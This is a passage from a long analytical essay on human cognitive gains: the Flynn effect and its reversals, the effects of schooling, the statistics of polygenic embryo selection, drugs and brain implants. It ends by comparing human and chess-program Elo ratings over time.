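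Much of the case against a genetic cause holds without the corrections, although the full match depends on them. Even with the simpler method, scores rose and then fell among men with the same parents, which a change in the mix of families could not cause.

But "environmental" covers a great deal. Bratsberg and Rogeberg say that their analysis doesn't identify the causes, and the design would pick up anything that changes with time and reaches one brother before the other, including the test becoming dated. If a word in the synonym section went out of use during the 1990s, a younger brother would be less likely to know it and would score lower without being any less able. We can therefore conclude from the comparison of brothers that genes did not move the scores, but not whether the underlying abilities changed.

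### Whether the scores still measure the same thing

Nordmo and colleagues addressed this second problem by testing for measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to the ability it measures in the same way in every generation. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues had earlier checked five intelligence tests for the same property.

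Nordmo and colleagues used multiple-group factor analysis, among other methods. This model gives each part of the test a loading, which is how strongly general ability affects the score on that part, and a starting level, which is the score expected from a man of average general ability. The analyst fits the model to each generation, then requires the loadings to be the same in all of them. If the model still fits the data well, the analyst requires the starting levels to be the same too. Differences in general ability can account for the differences in average scores only if the model still fits well after this last step.

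The Norwegian test did not measure ability consistently over the years. *The Demise of the Flynn Effect*, by the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux, reports that the loadings drifted and that the model fitted unacceptably badly whenever Nordmo and colleagues held the starting levels equal across years. Men with the same general ability could therefore expect different scores on the same part of the test, depending on when they took it.

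Their other method is the "multiple indicators, multiple causes" model, or MIMIC. It lets the year of testing influence both general ability and, directly, scores on single parts of the test. If the year directly influences matrices scores, for example, two men of equal general ability would get different matrices scores in different years. Nordmo and colleagues attributed the rise mostly to better performance on the matrices in particular and the fall to abilities specific to words and mathematics, and attributed neither to general ability.

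An invented example shows how the total can rise without a gain in general ability. Suppose all three parts have a loading of 0.8, so that a 10-point gain in general ability raises each of them by 8 points. Over some decades, the average matrices score rises by 12 points, the words score rises by 3 and the mathematics score doesn't change. The total, taken as a simple average, rises by 5. General ability can't be the only cause, because a gain large enough to raise the matrices score by 12 points would have raised the other two by 12 as well. The third column of the table shows how these figures can arise with no change in general ability.

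| Part | Observed change | If general ability did not change | If general ability rose by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | +12 | +12 specific | +8 general, +4 specific |
| Words | +3 | +3 specific | +8 general, −5 specific |
| Mathematics | 0 | 0 | +8 general, −8 specific |
| Total | +5 | +5 specific | +8 general, −3 specific |

The last column fits the observed changes equally well. In it, general ability rose by 10 points while people became worse at words and mathematics for separate reasons, perhaps because the test's vocabulary became dated and pupils stopped calculating by hand. Three averages can't determine four unknowns (one general change and three specific ones), so choosing between the columns requires an assumption beyond the data. A sensible one is to prefer the explanation with the fewest separate changes.

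A failed invariance test means the conscript scores can't be used as evidence that general ability rose, but it does much less to show that general ability stayed the same. Wahlkrantz and Melin make this point about the decline, quoting Nordmo and colleagues' caution that the trends "might be confounded by both changes in cognitive abilities and shifts in test characteristics". Cremieux quotes a blunter sentence from the same paper and claims that the population's intelligence has hardly changed beyond what demographic shifts would predict, which is a stronger conclusion than the Norwegian data support. The test also has only three parts, the minimum needed to estimate a single general factor without further assumptions, so it is a weak basis for conclusions about *g* in either direction.

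RiotIQ reports that Nordmo and colleagues attribute the falling scores to antiquated words in the test and a shift in Norwegian schools from calculating to understanding concepts. Another Norwegian team, whose work Wahlkrantz and Melin cite, rejected immigration as the cause and pointed to digital tools and outdated word lists. If these explanations are right, conscripts have become worse at arithmetic, a skill people now need less, but their vocabulary may not have shrunk, since they presumably know words that nobody used in 1954.

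### The record outside Norway

James Flynn, after whom the effect is named, first documented it in the United States. In a 2018 article quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *The Flynn Effect (Rising IQ Scores Over Time) Reverses* (2019), he wrote that Americans had gained 14 IQ points on the standard tests between 1932 and 1976 and that researchers had since found gains in at least 34 nations. The usual summary is 3 points a decade. A meta-analysis by Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) of studies from 1909 to 2013 found total gains of about 30 points in full-scale IQ, 35 in fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and 25 in crystallised intelligence (using knowledge already acquired).

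These totals are hard to take literally. If the average person of 2013 scores 100, a 30-point gain since 1909 means the average person then would score 70 on the same norms. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) gives 65 to 75 as the typical range for a diagnosis of intellectual disability, which also requires difficulties in everyday life. Hardly anyone believes that half the population of 1909 had such a disability. Either the scores changed in meaning, or they measure something narrower than "intelligence" suggests.

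In later decades, scores have fallen as well as risen. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. In a second 2018 article, which Conversable Economist also quotes, Flynn and Michael Shayer estimate that Nordic losses after 1995 average 6.85 points when projected over thirty years, or about 2.3 points a decade.

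Some reported declines have not held up when researchers checked for invariance. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) describes a French study that found falling scores between 1999 and 2009 on a Wechsler test, one of the standard individual IQ tests. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found that certain questions had become harder for people of the same ability. They found no evidence of a general decline.

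A decline in Germany has passed the same check. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, studied 19,474 secondary school students of about 15, who sat the test in 2012, 2018 or 2022 alongside the international PISA assessments. They had 14 minutes to continue 16 sequences of geometric figures. Scores fell by 4.68 to 5.17 IQ points a decade, and the questions worked the same way in all three years. Those rates seem to count 2012 to 2022 as eleven years. Over ten years, the same losses are 5.1 to 5.7 points.

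The 2012 students took the test on paper and the later ones took it on computers, which complicates the comparison. Scores fell by 3.8 to 4.9 points between 2012 and 2018, when the format changed, but by only 0.8 to 1.4 points from 2018 to 2022, when everyone used a computer. Oberleiter and colleagues treat the invariance result as ruling out an effect of format. But the check works mostly by comparing questions with one another, so if the screen made all of them harder to about the same degree, the result would look just like a loss of ability. The evidence is fairly good for a decline but weaker for one of 5 points a decade.

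In the United States, the gains seem to have slowed. Winter and colleagues used two studies in which the same people took an older and a newer Wechsler test. Norms go out of date as a population improves, so people score higher on the older test, and the difference shows how far the average has moved. In the larger study, 186 people aged 16 to 90 took the 2008 and 2024 editions of the adult test. In the other, 98 sixteen-year-olds took the 2014 children's test and the 2024 adult test. Both studies showed a gain of 1.2 points a decade, compared with 2.6 to 2.8 for the previous pair of adult editions. Flynn and Shayer, however, had reported that the historic rate of 3 points a decade continued in the United States until 2014. Winter and colleagues had small samples and warn against applying their result to children.

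An average can also hide opposite trends. Winter and colleagues describe a study of more than 10,000 American adolescents in which scores on a reasoning test rose by about 3.5 points a decade among those with IQs above 130 and fell by 4.9 among those below 70. Thirteen-year-olds gained 2.3 points and eighteen-year-olds lost 1.7. In Britain, Flynn and Shayer found the opposite pattern on tests based on Jean Piaget's stages of childhood development, with large losses among the highest scorers and possible gains among lower scorers. In Denmark, the earlier gains had been mainly among lower scorers.

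### What rose

Flynn believed that the gains were real and that changes in everyday life had caused them. His example was his old basketball team, which came back after a few years away and lost heavily to the current players, who could shoot and pass with either hand. He thought the younger players had grown up with a more demanding version of the game, and doubted that they had better genes for it. In the same way, he argued, more schooling and more demanding jobs and leisure gave people more mental exercise. Small improvements then led to further ones, because as the average level of education rose, people got more education to keep up, which raised the average again.

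Flynn wrote that the IQ gains "are not destined to persist like the law of gravity". He saw signs of diminishing returns from the changes that had started them, including smaller families, better schools, wider access to university and better health.

There is strong evidence that people improved at particular skills. Scores on the parts of the Norwegian test changed at different times and in different directions, and most studies of the question find that gains aren't larger on tests that track *g* more closely. This fits well with Flynn's account of mental exercise, in which people get better at what they practise and worse at what they give up. Oberleiter and colleagues similarly speculate that German students do fewer puzzles and read fewer maps now that they have smartphones, although their study didn't measure how students spent their time.

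General ability may have risen too. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,187 children from a twin study in Louisville, Kentucky, who took one or more of three editions of the Wechsler children's test between 1957 and 1999. Many took the test at several ages, so the researchers could separate generational differences from the effects of growing up. The Flynn effect showed up in two independent ways, as children born later scored higher on the same edition and scores dropped whenever a new edition with stricter norms arrived. Full-scale IQ rose by 3.05 points a decade between birth cohorts, and the verbal and non-verbal halves of the test rose almost equally. When the researchers modelled a single general factor, it rose by 3.10 points a decade.

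That last figure comes from a model in which every subtest gains in proportion to its loading on the general factor. When Giangrande and colleagues dropped this assumption for one subtest at a time, eight of the eleven departed from it. Several non-verbal subtests had gained more than the general factor predicted, and several verbal ones, especially vocabulary, had gained less. The significant deviations between birth cohorts ranged from 1.1 to 3.3 IQ points a decade, compared with an overall gain of 3.1. The single-factor model also fitted the data poorly, scoring about 0.62 on an index where analysts usually look for at least 0.95. The Louisville data are therefore compatible with a rise in *g*, but the estimated size of that rise depends on an assumption that does not hold for most of the subtests.

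Some critics call gains that don't follow *g* "hollow". Giangrande and colleagues reject the label, arguing that *g* is a statistical summary and not intelligence itself. They point out that the damage done by iodine deficiency or a brain injury doesn't follow *g* exactly either, yet nobody dismisses it as hollow. This is a good argument that the gains matter, but it doesn't show whether people became better at thinking in general, because a set of valuable but separate improvements would produce the same scores.

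Austrian data raise the possibility that *g* is becoming a poorer summary of people's abilities. Andrzejewski and colleagues compared 1,392 people who took the same test around 2005, 2011 and 2018. Scores rose on every part, from about 3 IQ points for verbal comprehension to nearly 14 for numerical reasoning, while the share of variation that a single common factor could explain fell from 90.8 to 89.2 per cent. If people increasingly specialise, each may become very good at a few things, so that skill in one area is a weaker guide to skill in another.

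But a drop of 1.6 percentage points is small, and it was not statistically significant. The 2005 sample also wasn't representative of the population in age and sex, which makes the largest gains doubtful. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024), another Vienna study, however, reports direct evidence that the links between abilities are weakening and suggests specialisation as a possible cause.

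Another explanation for the gains is that people became used to this sort of test. Cremieux mentions the view that children now meet puzzles resembling figure matrices in video games and books. This would explain why matrix scores rose so much more than mathematics scores in Norway. The Nordic armed forces keep the questions confidential, so conscripts can hardly have practised on them, but familiarity with the type of puzzle could still help.

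Familiarity explains the later results less well. Video games did not become rarer after 1993, yet the Norwegian matrices scores levelled off, and German students later got worse at a similar kind of puzzle. A ceiling might account for the Norwegian plateau but not for the German decline. Familiarity also can't easily explain why Louisville children gained as much on the verbal half of the test as on the non-verbal half. It probably contributed to the rise, especially on the matrices, but the studies here don't show how much.

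### The human rate

The table gives the main results in IQ points per decade and shows how many years a 15-point change (one standard deviation) would take at each rate.

| People tested | Period | Ability | Points per decade | Years for 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many countries, pooled | 1909–2013 | Full-scale IQ | +2.9 | 52 |
| Many countries, pooled | 1909–2013 | Fluid | +3.4 | 45 |
| Many countries, pooled | 1909–2013 | Crystallised | +2.4 | 62 |
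| Americans | 1932–1976 | Full-scale IQ | +3.2 | 47 |
| Americans aged 16 to 90 | 2008–2024 editions | Full-scale IQ | +1.2 | 125 |
| Nordic countries | After 1995 | Various tests | −2.3 | 66, falling |
| German students of about 15 | 2012–2022 | Figure sequences | −4.7 to −5.2 | 29 to 32, falling |

Whether human test scores are rising or falling depends on the period, the country and the ability tested. For most of the twentieth century, scores rose in nearly every country with data. Since the 1990s they have risen in some countries and fallen in others, and scores from the same generation of Norwegians held steady on one part of a test but fell on the other two. Anyone who compares machines with a single human rate has to choose one of these figures, and that choice can determine whether humans appear to be improving slowly or declining.

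Sustained changes in a population's average IQ have mostly stayed within about 5 points a decade in either direction, and 3 points a decade is a fair figure for the twentieth-century rise. At that rate, the average takes 50 years to rise 15 points, for example from 100 to 115 on fixed norms. An average person would then outscore about 84 per cent of the original norming sample.

The 50-year crossing time applies to test scores. It would apply to ability only if the test were invariant, and the Norwegian test isn't. In many rich countries, scores also no longer rise that fast. At the recent American rate, the same rise would take 125 years, and where scores are falling, the average will not reach the upper mark unless the trend reverses.

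## Raising human ability on purpose: schooling, embryo selection and brain interfaces

The twentieth-century rise in test scores was mostly a by-product of other changes. Governments built schools and families had fewer children for reasons that had little to do with IQ. The historical rate of about 3 points a decade therefore doesn't show how fast human ability could rise if people tried to raise it. Of the deliberate methods, schooling has by far the most evidence. Embryo selection, which is related to the genetic engineering Hawking had in mind but more modest, has the gains that are easiest to calculate.

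### What a year of schooling adds

People with more education score higher on intelligence tests, partly because children who score well tend to stay in education longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 142 estimates from studies of more than 600,000 people, which used three designs to try to remove this selection effect.

| Design | Who is compared | Average age at the final test | Gain per extra year |
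|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier score as a control | People with equal childhood scores but different amounts of education | 63 | 1.2 points |
| Change in the law | People with and without an extra period of compulsory schooling | 48 | 2.1 points |
| School-entry cutoff | Children born just before and just after the date that decides their school year | 10 | 5.2 points |

The cutoff design works because two children born a few days apart can differ by a full year of schooling. It gives the largest estimates of gains, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob advise caution because they found no study that followed the children into adulthood. Many of the tests also covered material that schools teach directly, such as arithmetic and reading. The gain was 6.2 points on these tests and 3.8 on the others.

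Changes in school-leaving laws provide better evidence of a lasting effect, because the gains from them showed no sign of fading with age. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, with districts switching at different times. Brinch and Galloway, whose study is in the meta-analysis, used conscripts' test scores to estimate a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year. Longer schooling probably explains part of the Norwegian rise. But such a law affects only pupils who would otherwise have left, and those who already stay longer might gain less from an extra year.

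The estimate of 1.2 points is the most doubtful. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, point out that a childhood test measures ability imperfectly. Of two people with the same score, the more able one is more likely to go to university, so part of the estimated gain from university is a difference that already existed. When they reanalysed data on people born in Britain in 1970, correcting for this error and for an adult numeracy test that could not distinguish among the best performers, the estimated gain fell to 0.4 points for each year of higher education.

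Researchers also disagree about whether schooling raises general ability (*g*). Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten varied tests at about 70. If education raised *g*, every score should have risen in proportion to its loading on *g*. A model in which education affected only *g* fitted the data well, but one in which it separately improved scores on seven of the tests, with no effect on *g*, fitted better. The results therefore favour specific gains but do not rule out a general one.

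Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, applied the cutoff design to 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11. A year of school added about 3 IQ points to crystallised intelligence, 2 to fluid intelligence and 2 to working memory (holding information in mind while using it). By contrast, the three Scottish tests that showed no separate gain all measured working memory. Judd and colleagues also found a similar rise in *g*, but they calculated *g* from the same tests, so it would have risen even if schooling had improved each skill separately. Their design is better for showing that schooling causes gains, but Ritchie and colleagues tested more directly whether the gains are general.

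If a country lengthened average schooling by one year every decade and each year added 2 points, school-leavers' scores would rise by 2 points a decade, somewhat less than the average twentieth-century gain. This could not continue for long, because people would eventually spend most of their working lives in school. Eriksson and colleagues also found that the first two years of higher education add more per year than later ones. Better teaching, perhaps with AI tutors, could raise the gain per year without adding years, but these studies measured only time spent in education.

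### How embryo selection works

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and transfer one or more of the embryos to the womb. With embryo selection, a laboratory first reads each embryo's DNA and calculates a polygenic score for a trait. The score adds up the effects of a very large number of genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it was associated with the trait in a large study of other people. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. The procedure does not alter DNA, so they can choose only among the combinations of genes their embryos already have.

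A short formula gives the average gain over choosing an embryo at random:

expected gain = expected maximum of *n* draws × 15 × *R* ÷ √2

The first term depends on the number of embryos, *n*. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by 15 converts standard deviations to IQ points. *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts, so *R* is the correlation between score and IQ. The √2 is there because embryos from the same couple have half as much variance in their scores as unrelated people.

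If the score predicts 5 per cent of the variation, *R* is about 0.224. The expected gain from ten embryos is then 1.54 × 15 × 0.224 ÷ 1.41, or about 3.7 points. The table gives the gain for other numbers of embryos and more accurate scores.

| Embryos | Expected maximum | Gain if *R*² = 0.05 | Gain if *R*² = 0.19 | Gain if *R*² = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
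| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 11.6 | 15.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.7 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain in ability. A better genetic score helps more, but the gain grows with the square root of the variation the score predicts, so the score has to predict four times as much variation to double the gain.

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) checked this kind of calculation by simulation. The researchers paired real genomes at random, simulated embryos from each pair and scored them with the best published predictor, which explained 4.3 per cent of the variation in IQ. The average gain from choosing the top-scoring embryo was about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five.

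A typical IVF cycle produces three to eight viable embryos, so patients can expect closer to five than ten. The share of embryos with the wrong number of chromosomes also rises with the mother's age, from 35 per cent at age 35 to 60 per cent at age 40, and the highest-scoring embryo may fail to implant. In the formula, cutting the number of usable embryos from ten to five reduces the gain from 3.7 points to 2.8.

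Scores also tend to be less accurate within families than across the population. Martschenko and Trejo explain in Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* that genetically similar people also tend to live in similar places and social circumstances, which polygenic scores partly reflect. Siblings grow up in the same home, so that part of the score can't distinguish between them. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* therefore stresses that embryo scores need testing on siblings. Judd and colleagues compared siblings and found that the effect of their polygenic score on crystallised intelligence was about half as large within families as between them. If *R* halved, the gain from ten embryos would drop from 3.7 points to 1.8.

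These are averages, and individual children would vary widely around them. In an optimistic example from Karavani and colleagues, average parents choose from ten embryos using a score that predicts 15 per cent of the variation in IQ. The child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95 per cent range runs from 88 to 125, and the child has about a one-in-four chance of scoring below 100.

They also looked at 28 large families with adult children, for whom they had data on height but not intelligence. The child with the highest polygenic score for height was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family average in five.

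Selection can also have side effects, because many genetic variants influence several traits. Variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with a higher risk of autism and anorexia, but a lower risk of most other psychiatric disorders. Parents who select for several traits at once will gain less on each.

### What companies claimed in 2026

Several American companies now sell embryo scores. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reports that Herasight screens embryos for health risks and for traits including height, longevity and IQ. Its competitor Nucleus Genomics announced a new model in September 2026. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) quotes Nucleus's founder as saying the model "can optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points".

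The 14 points are the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who don't select would get an average embryo rather than the worst one, so the gain from selection is half as large. The company's own white paper gives about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five, which is still around twice the estimate by Karavani and colleagues.

The company's arithmetic is correct. It reports that the score accounts for about 19 per cent of the variance in ability between siblings, and putting 0.19 into the formula gives 7.1 points for ten embryos and 5.4 for five. The claim therefore depends on whether the 19 per cent figure is right. Nucleus tested the score on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. This is the right kind of test, but the siblings were all of European ancestry, and scores generally work less well for other groups. Nucleus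 also adjusted the figure upward to account for the unreliability of the Biobank's short reasoning test. The adjustment is legitimate, but the result then depends on how well the company estimated the test's reliability.

Independent estimates of the maximum gain differ. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* calculates that even the best possible predictor of this type, with an *R*² of roughly 0.13, would gain only about 6 points from ten embryos. *Embryo selection*, an online cost-benefit analysis, puts the limit at 9 points, assuming that common variants can explain a third of the variation in intelligence scores. The Nucleus claim falls between these limits, so it is possible but not safely established.

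A week before the launch, the advertising industry's National Advertising Division found that Nucleus had not shown that its IVF service could accurately pick out the smartest embryo, and recommended that the company stop implying it could. Nucleus said it would appeal. Selecting embryos by score could still raise intelligence on average, even if it often missed the smartest one. In the height data, the top-scoring child was usually not the tallest, but choosing by score would have raised average height.

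Doctors' organisations object to any sale of the tests. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that the technology was unproven and "should not be used clinically at this time". No one has yet measured the adult IQ of people selected this way. The evidence comes from applying the scores to siblings born without selection.

### From one child to a population

The effect of embryo selection on a whole population is the gain per child multiplied by the share of births that involve selection. If 1 per cent of births involve selection and each gains 3.7 points, the average newborn's expected IQ rises by about 0.04 points. If the next generation selects at the same rate, the average rises by another 0.04. With a generation of 30 years, that is about 0.001 points a year.

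| Share of births | Gain per selected child | Rise in the average per generation | Rise per decade | Years for 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 12,000 |
| 1% | 7 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 6,400 |
| 10% | 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 640 |
| 100% | 3.7 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 120 |
| 100% | 7 | 7 | 2.3 | 64 |

These figures assume that selected children pass on the full genetic gain, that the score stays accurate and that couples who select have as many children as others. Even so, universal selection at the level Nucleus claims would raise average IQ more slowly than it rose during the twentieth century. It would also require every prospective mother to go through IVF, which is expensive and physically demanding. At realistic levels of use, the effect would be too small for any IQ survey to detect.

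In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) similarly expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. A small average gain can have a larger effect on the proportion of people with very high scores. If selection raised the expected IQ of average parents' child by 7 points, the child's chance of an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 180. But if 1 per cent of births involved selection, the number of people above 145 would grow by only about 3 per cent.

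All of these gains also come only after the children grow up. An embryo chosen in 2026 will become an adult in about 2045, and researchers can't confirm that selection worked, or correct a mistake in the score, until they can test the selected children as adults. Adults already alive gain nothing, so the population average rises more slowly than the average among newborns.

### Repeated selection and gene editing

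Animal breeding gives some reason to expect much larger gains. Cattle breeders can now estimate a bull's genetic value from its DNA at birth, so they can breed from the best young males without waiting years for other evidence. Karavani and colleagues attribute most of this method's recent success to shorter generations. Breeders also choose from a whole population, which has twice as much genetic variance as a single family.

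Human generations could in theory become far shorter still, with several passing in the laboratory before anyone was born. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from stem cells taken from the best embryo, combine them with eggs or sperm from other selected embryos, then score the resulting embryos and repeat. Five rounds at 3.7 points each would add about 18 points, and five at 7 points would add 35. Shulman and Bostrom thought that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could enable "very large changes" if they worked in humans.

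The simple multiplication probably overstates the gain. Scientists build polygenic scores from data on ordinary people, and many of the variants in a score only mark the position of another variant that affects the trait. Each time the genes are reshuffled, some of these links break and the score becomes less accurate. Selection also uses up the genetic variation it depends on, and inbreeding becomes a danger unless the process starts with many unrelated people. Too few people have IQs above about 150 to give the tests a reliable comparison group, so it would be hard to say what a further 20 points meant.

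Karavani and colleagues judged in 2019 that human eggs and sperm made from stem cells were not close to practical use. Selective breeding has caused serious health problems in farm animals, including dairy cattle and broiler chickens. A child born after several generations of selection in the laboratory could have harmful combinations of genes that no previous person had carried, and nobody would find out until the child was born or had grown up.

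With gene editing, scientists could in principle add every favourable variant they knew of, rather than choosing among existing embryos. But each variant has a tiny effect. If a typical edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 15 points would take 75 successful edits, each at a variant that really affects ability. Each edit also risks unintended damage to the DNA and may reach only some of the embryo's cells. Even Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly, whose company would have an interest in the technology, said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

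The usual genetic studies also miss rare variants. Karavani and colleagues cite a family-based study which found that more than half of the variation in cognitive ability came from these variants. Finding them would raise the limit on what embryo selection and gene editing could achieve, but would require complete genome sequences and test scores from a very large number of people.

### Drugs, training and implants

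Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait for a new generation. The best known are stimulant drugs. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) pooled trials in people without a disorder. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance by an average of 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil, which keeps people awake, by 0.12. There was no reliable benefit from d-amphetamine. On an IQ scale, the first two effects would be about 3 and 2 points, but the trials measured particular skills such as recall and sustained attention. A second year on the drug also wouldn't add another 3 points, so a population that took it up would make one small gain at best.

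Working-memory training seems to have little or no effect on reasoning, although it once looked more promising because working memory correlates strongly with reasoning. Trainees spend weeks on tasks such as recalling which letter appeared three steps earlier. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence*, pooled the trials and found clear improvement on similar memory tasks. But trainees' non-verbal reasoning improved by only about 0.05 standard deviations more than that of people who had spent the time on another activity. This difference is less than one IQ point and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

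Brain-computer interfaces, which Hawking hoped would help people keep up with machines, read signals from the brain and turn them into commands. The implants in human trials mainly restore abilities lost to paralysis, such as controlling a cursor or speaking. In a 2023 trial at Stanford University, a woman who could no longer speak clearly because of a disease communicated at 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain, although the system got about a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis reported 97.5 per cent accuracy for a man with the same disease, at about 32 words a minute. Both speeds are well below the roughly 160 words a minute of ordinary conversation.

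These patients benefit enormously, but the devices do not yet let them communicate as fast as ordinary speech. The two speech trials measured communication, not reasoning, and no trial has shown that an implant improves reasoning in healthy people. A faster connection might let healthy users operate a computer more quickly, which would improve their assisted performance but not their unaided ability. They would also have to accept brain surgery, with its risk of bleeding and infection.

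## Chess and Go: people and machines on one rating scale

Chess has a rating scale that includes both people and machines, unlike the measures of human gains described so far. The World Chess Federation, FIDE, has rated people since 1971, and a Swedish association's ratings of chess programs go back to 1984. Tracking the top-rated player in each record over time makes it possible to compare the best machines with the best humans instead of an average.

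### What a rating difference means

The Elo system starts from results. Suppose every player has a certain strength, and two players share the points from a long match in proportion to their strengths, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Player A can then expect a share equal to A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. A rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, plus any constant. If A's rating is *d* points above B's, A is 10^(*d*/400) times as strong, and A's share becomes:

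expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

| Rating gap | Ratio of points | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 700 | 56 to 1 | 98.3% |

An expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it is not the same as a chance of winning. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, put Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human, about 700 points below the program Stockfish 16. They give the program a 99.9 per cent chance of winning and conclude that Carlsen would need about 1,000 games to have a chance of winning one. These figures don't fit the rating formula, which gives an expected score of 99.9 per cent only at a gap of 1,200 points. With a gap of 700, Carlsen would score nearly two points per hundred games, probably from three or four draws.

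A 100-point gap in Elo rating means that the stronger player should score 64 per cent, whether the players are rated around 1500 or around 2700. Game results can contradict this equal spacing, whereas testers stipulate that IQ points are equally spaced. If A is rated 200 points above B, and B 200 above C, then A should score 91 per cent against C, and a long match would show whether this happens.

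The zero point, however, is arbitrary. Regan, Macieja and Haworth point out in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* that if FIDE had added 1,000 to every rating in 1971, and to the starting rating of every new player since, players would be ranked in the same order today. A player rated 2800 is not twice as good as one rated 1400, since the extra 1,000 points would put the same two players at 3800 and 2400.

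The underlying strengths do have ratios, since every 120 rating points between two players double the ratio of their expected scores. A program that gains a steady 54 rating points a year therefore multiplies its strength by about 1.36 every year. Whether this counts as linear or exponential progress depends on whether we plot the rating or the strength, as Felten conceded in his posts on the Singularity.

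### Linking people and programs

Only differences between ratings have meaning, so ratings from two groups that never play each other can't be compared. Chess programs mostly play other programs. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) puts Stockfish 18 at 4103, but for a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions. *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, one tester's ranking of programs in ordinary chess, gives those in fifth to tenth place ratings between about 3640 and 3720. We can't work out from either list how many points Carlsen would score against these programs.

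The link can come from games between the two groups or from analysis of their moves. Regan and colleagues tried move analysis on two human groups, using 220 games from the 2011 Canadian Open. They tentatively concluded that Canadians' international ratings were too low for the quality of their moves, probably because Canadians had few chances to play in international events.

The link between program and human ratings was most reliable while the two were close in strength. Once a program wins nearly every game, a few more or fewer draws can shift its estimated lead by hundreds of points. The date when programs overtook people is therefore easier to establish than the size of their lead today.

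### The two records

The earliest machine ratings are the least reliable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), written mainly by Katja Grace, starts with a 1957 program, which a graph by Moravec rates at about 800, the level of a human beginner. Moravec doesn't seem to give a source, and another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950. The Swedish list gives firmer figures from 1984. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the leading program that year was rated 1631 and ran on a 4 MHz processor.

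| Date | Best human | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | no FIDE ratings yet | about 800 |
| 1972 | 2785 (Fischer) | – |
| 1984–85 | 2720 (Kasparov) | 1631 |
| 1999 | 2851 (Kasparov) | – |
| 2002 | – | 2712 |
| 2006 | record still 2851 | 2902 |
| 2014 | 2882 (Carlsen) | – |
| 2019 | 2872 (Carlsen) | 3529 |
| 2020 | – | 3558 |
| December 2026 | 2804 (Carlsen) | – |

Bobby Fischer's figure comes from *Rating Inflation* (2014), and the latest one for Carlsen from Report's *FIDE reytinqi* (2026).

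Deep Blue's famous win over Kasparov in 1997 doesn't settle when machines overtook people, because two equally strong players would often produce its score of 3½ to 2½ over six games. AI Impacts instead uses 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish list, higher than Kasparov's record and any rating a human has achieved since. *A closer look* dates the overtaking to 2005, with a different program. Programs that anyone could buy therefore overtook the best humans in the mid-2000s, whatever Deep Blue's true strength.

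Between 1984 and 2019, the best chess program gained about 54 rating points a year. The best human rating rose by 4.5 points a year between 1985 and 2019, about a twelfth as fast. Programs improved fairly steadily, by 58 points a year up to 2006 and 47 a year from then until 2020. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 50 to 70 per cent of the gains to better algorithms rather than better hardware.

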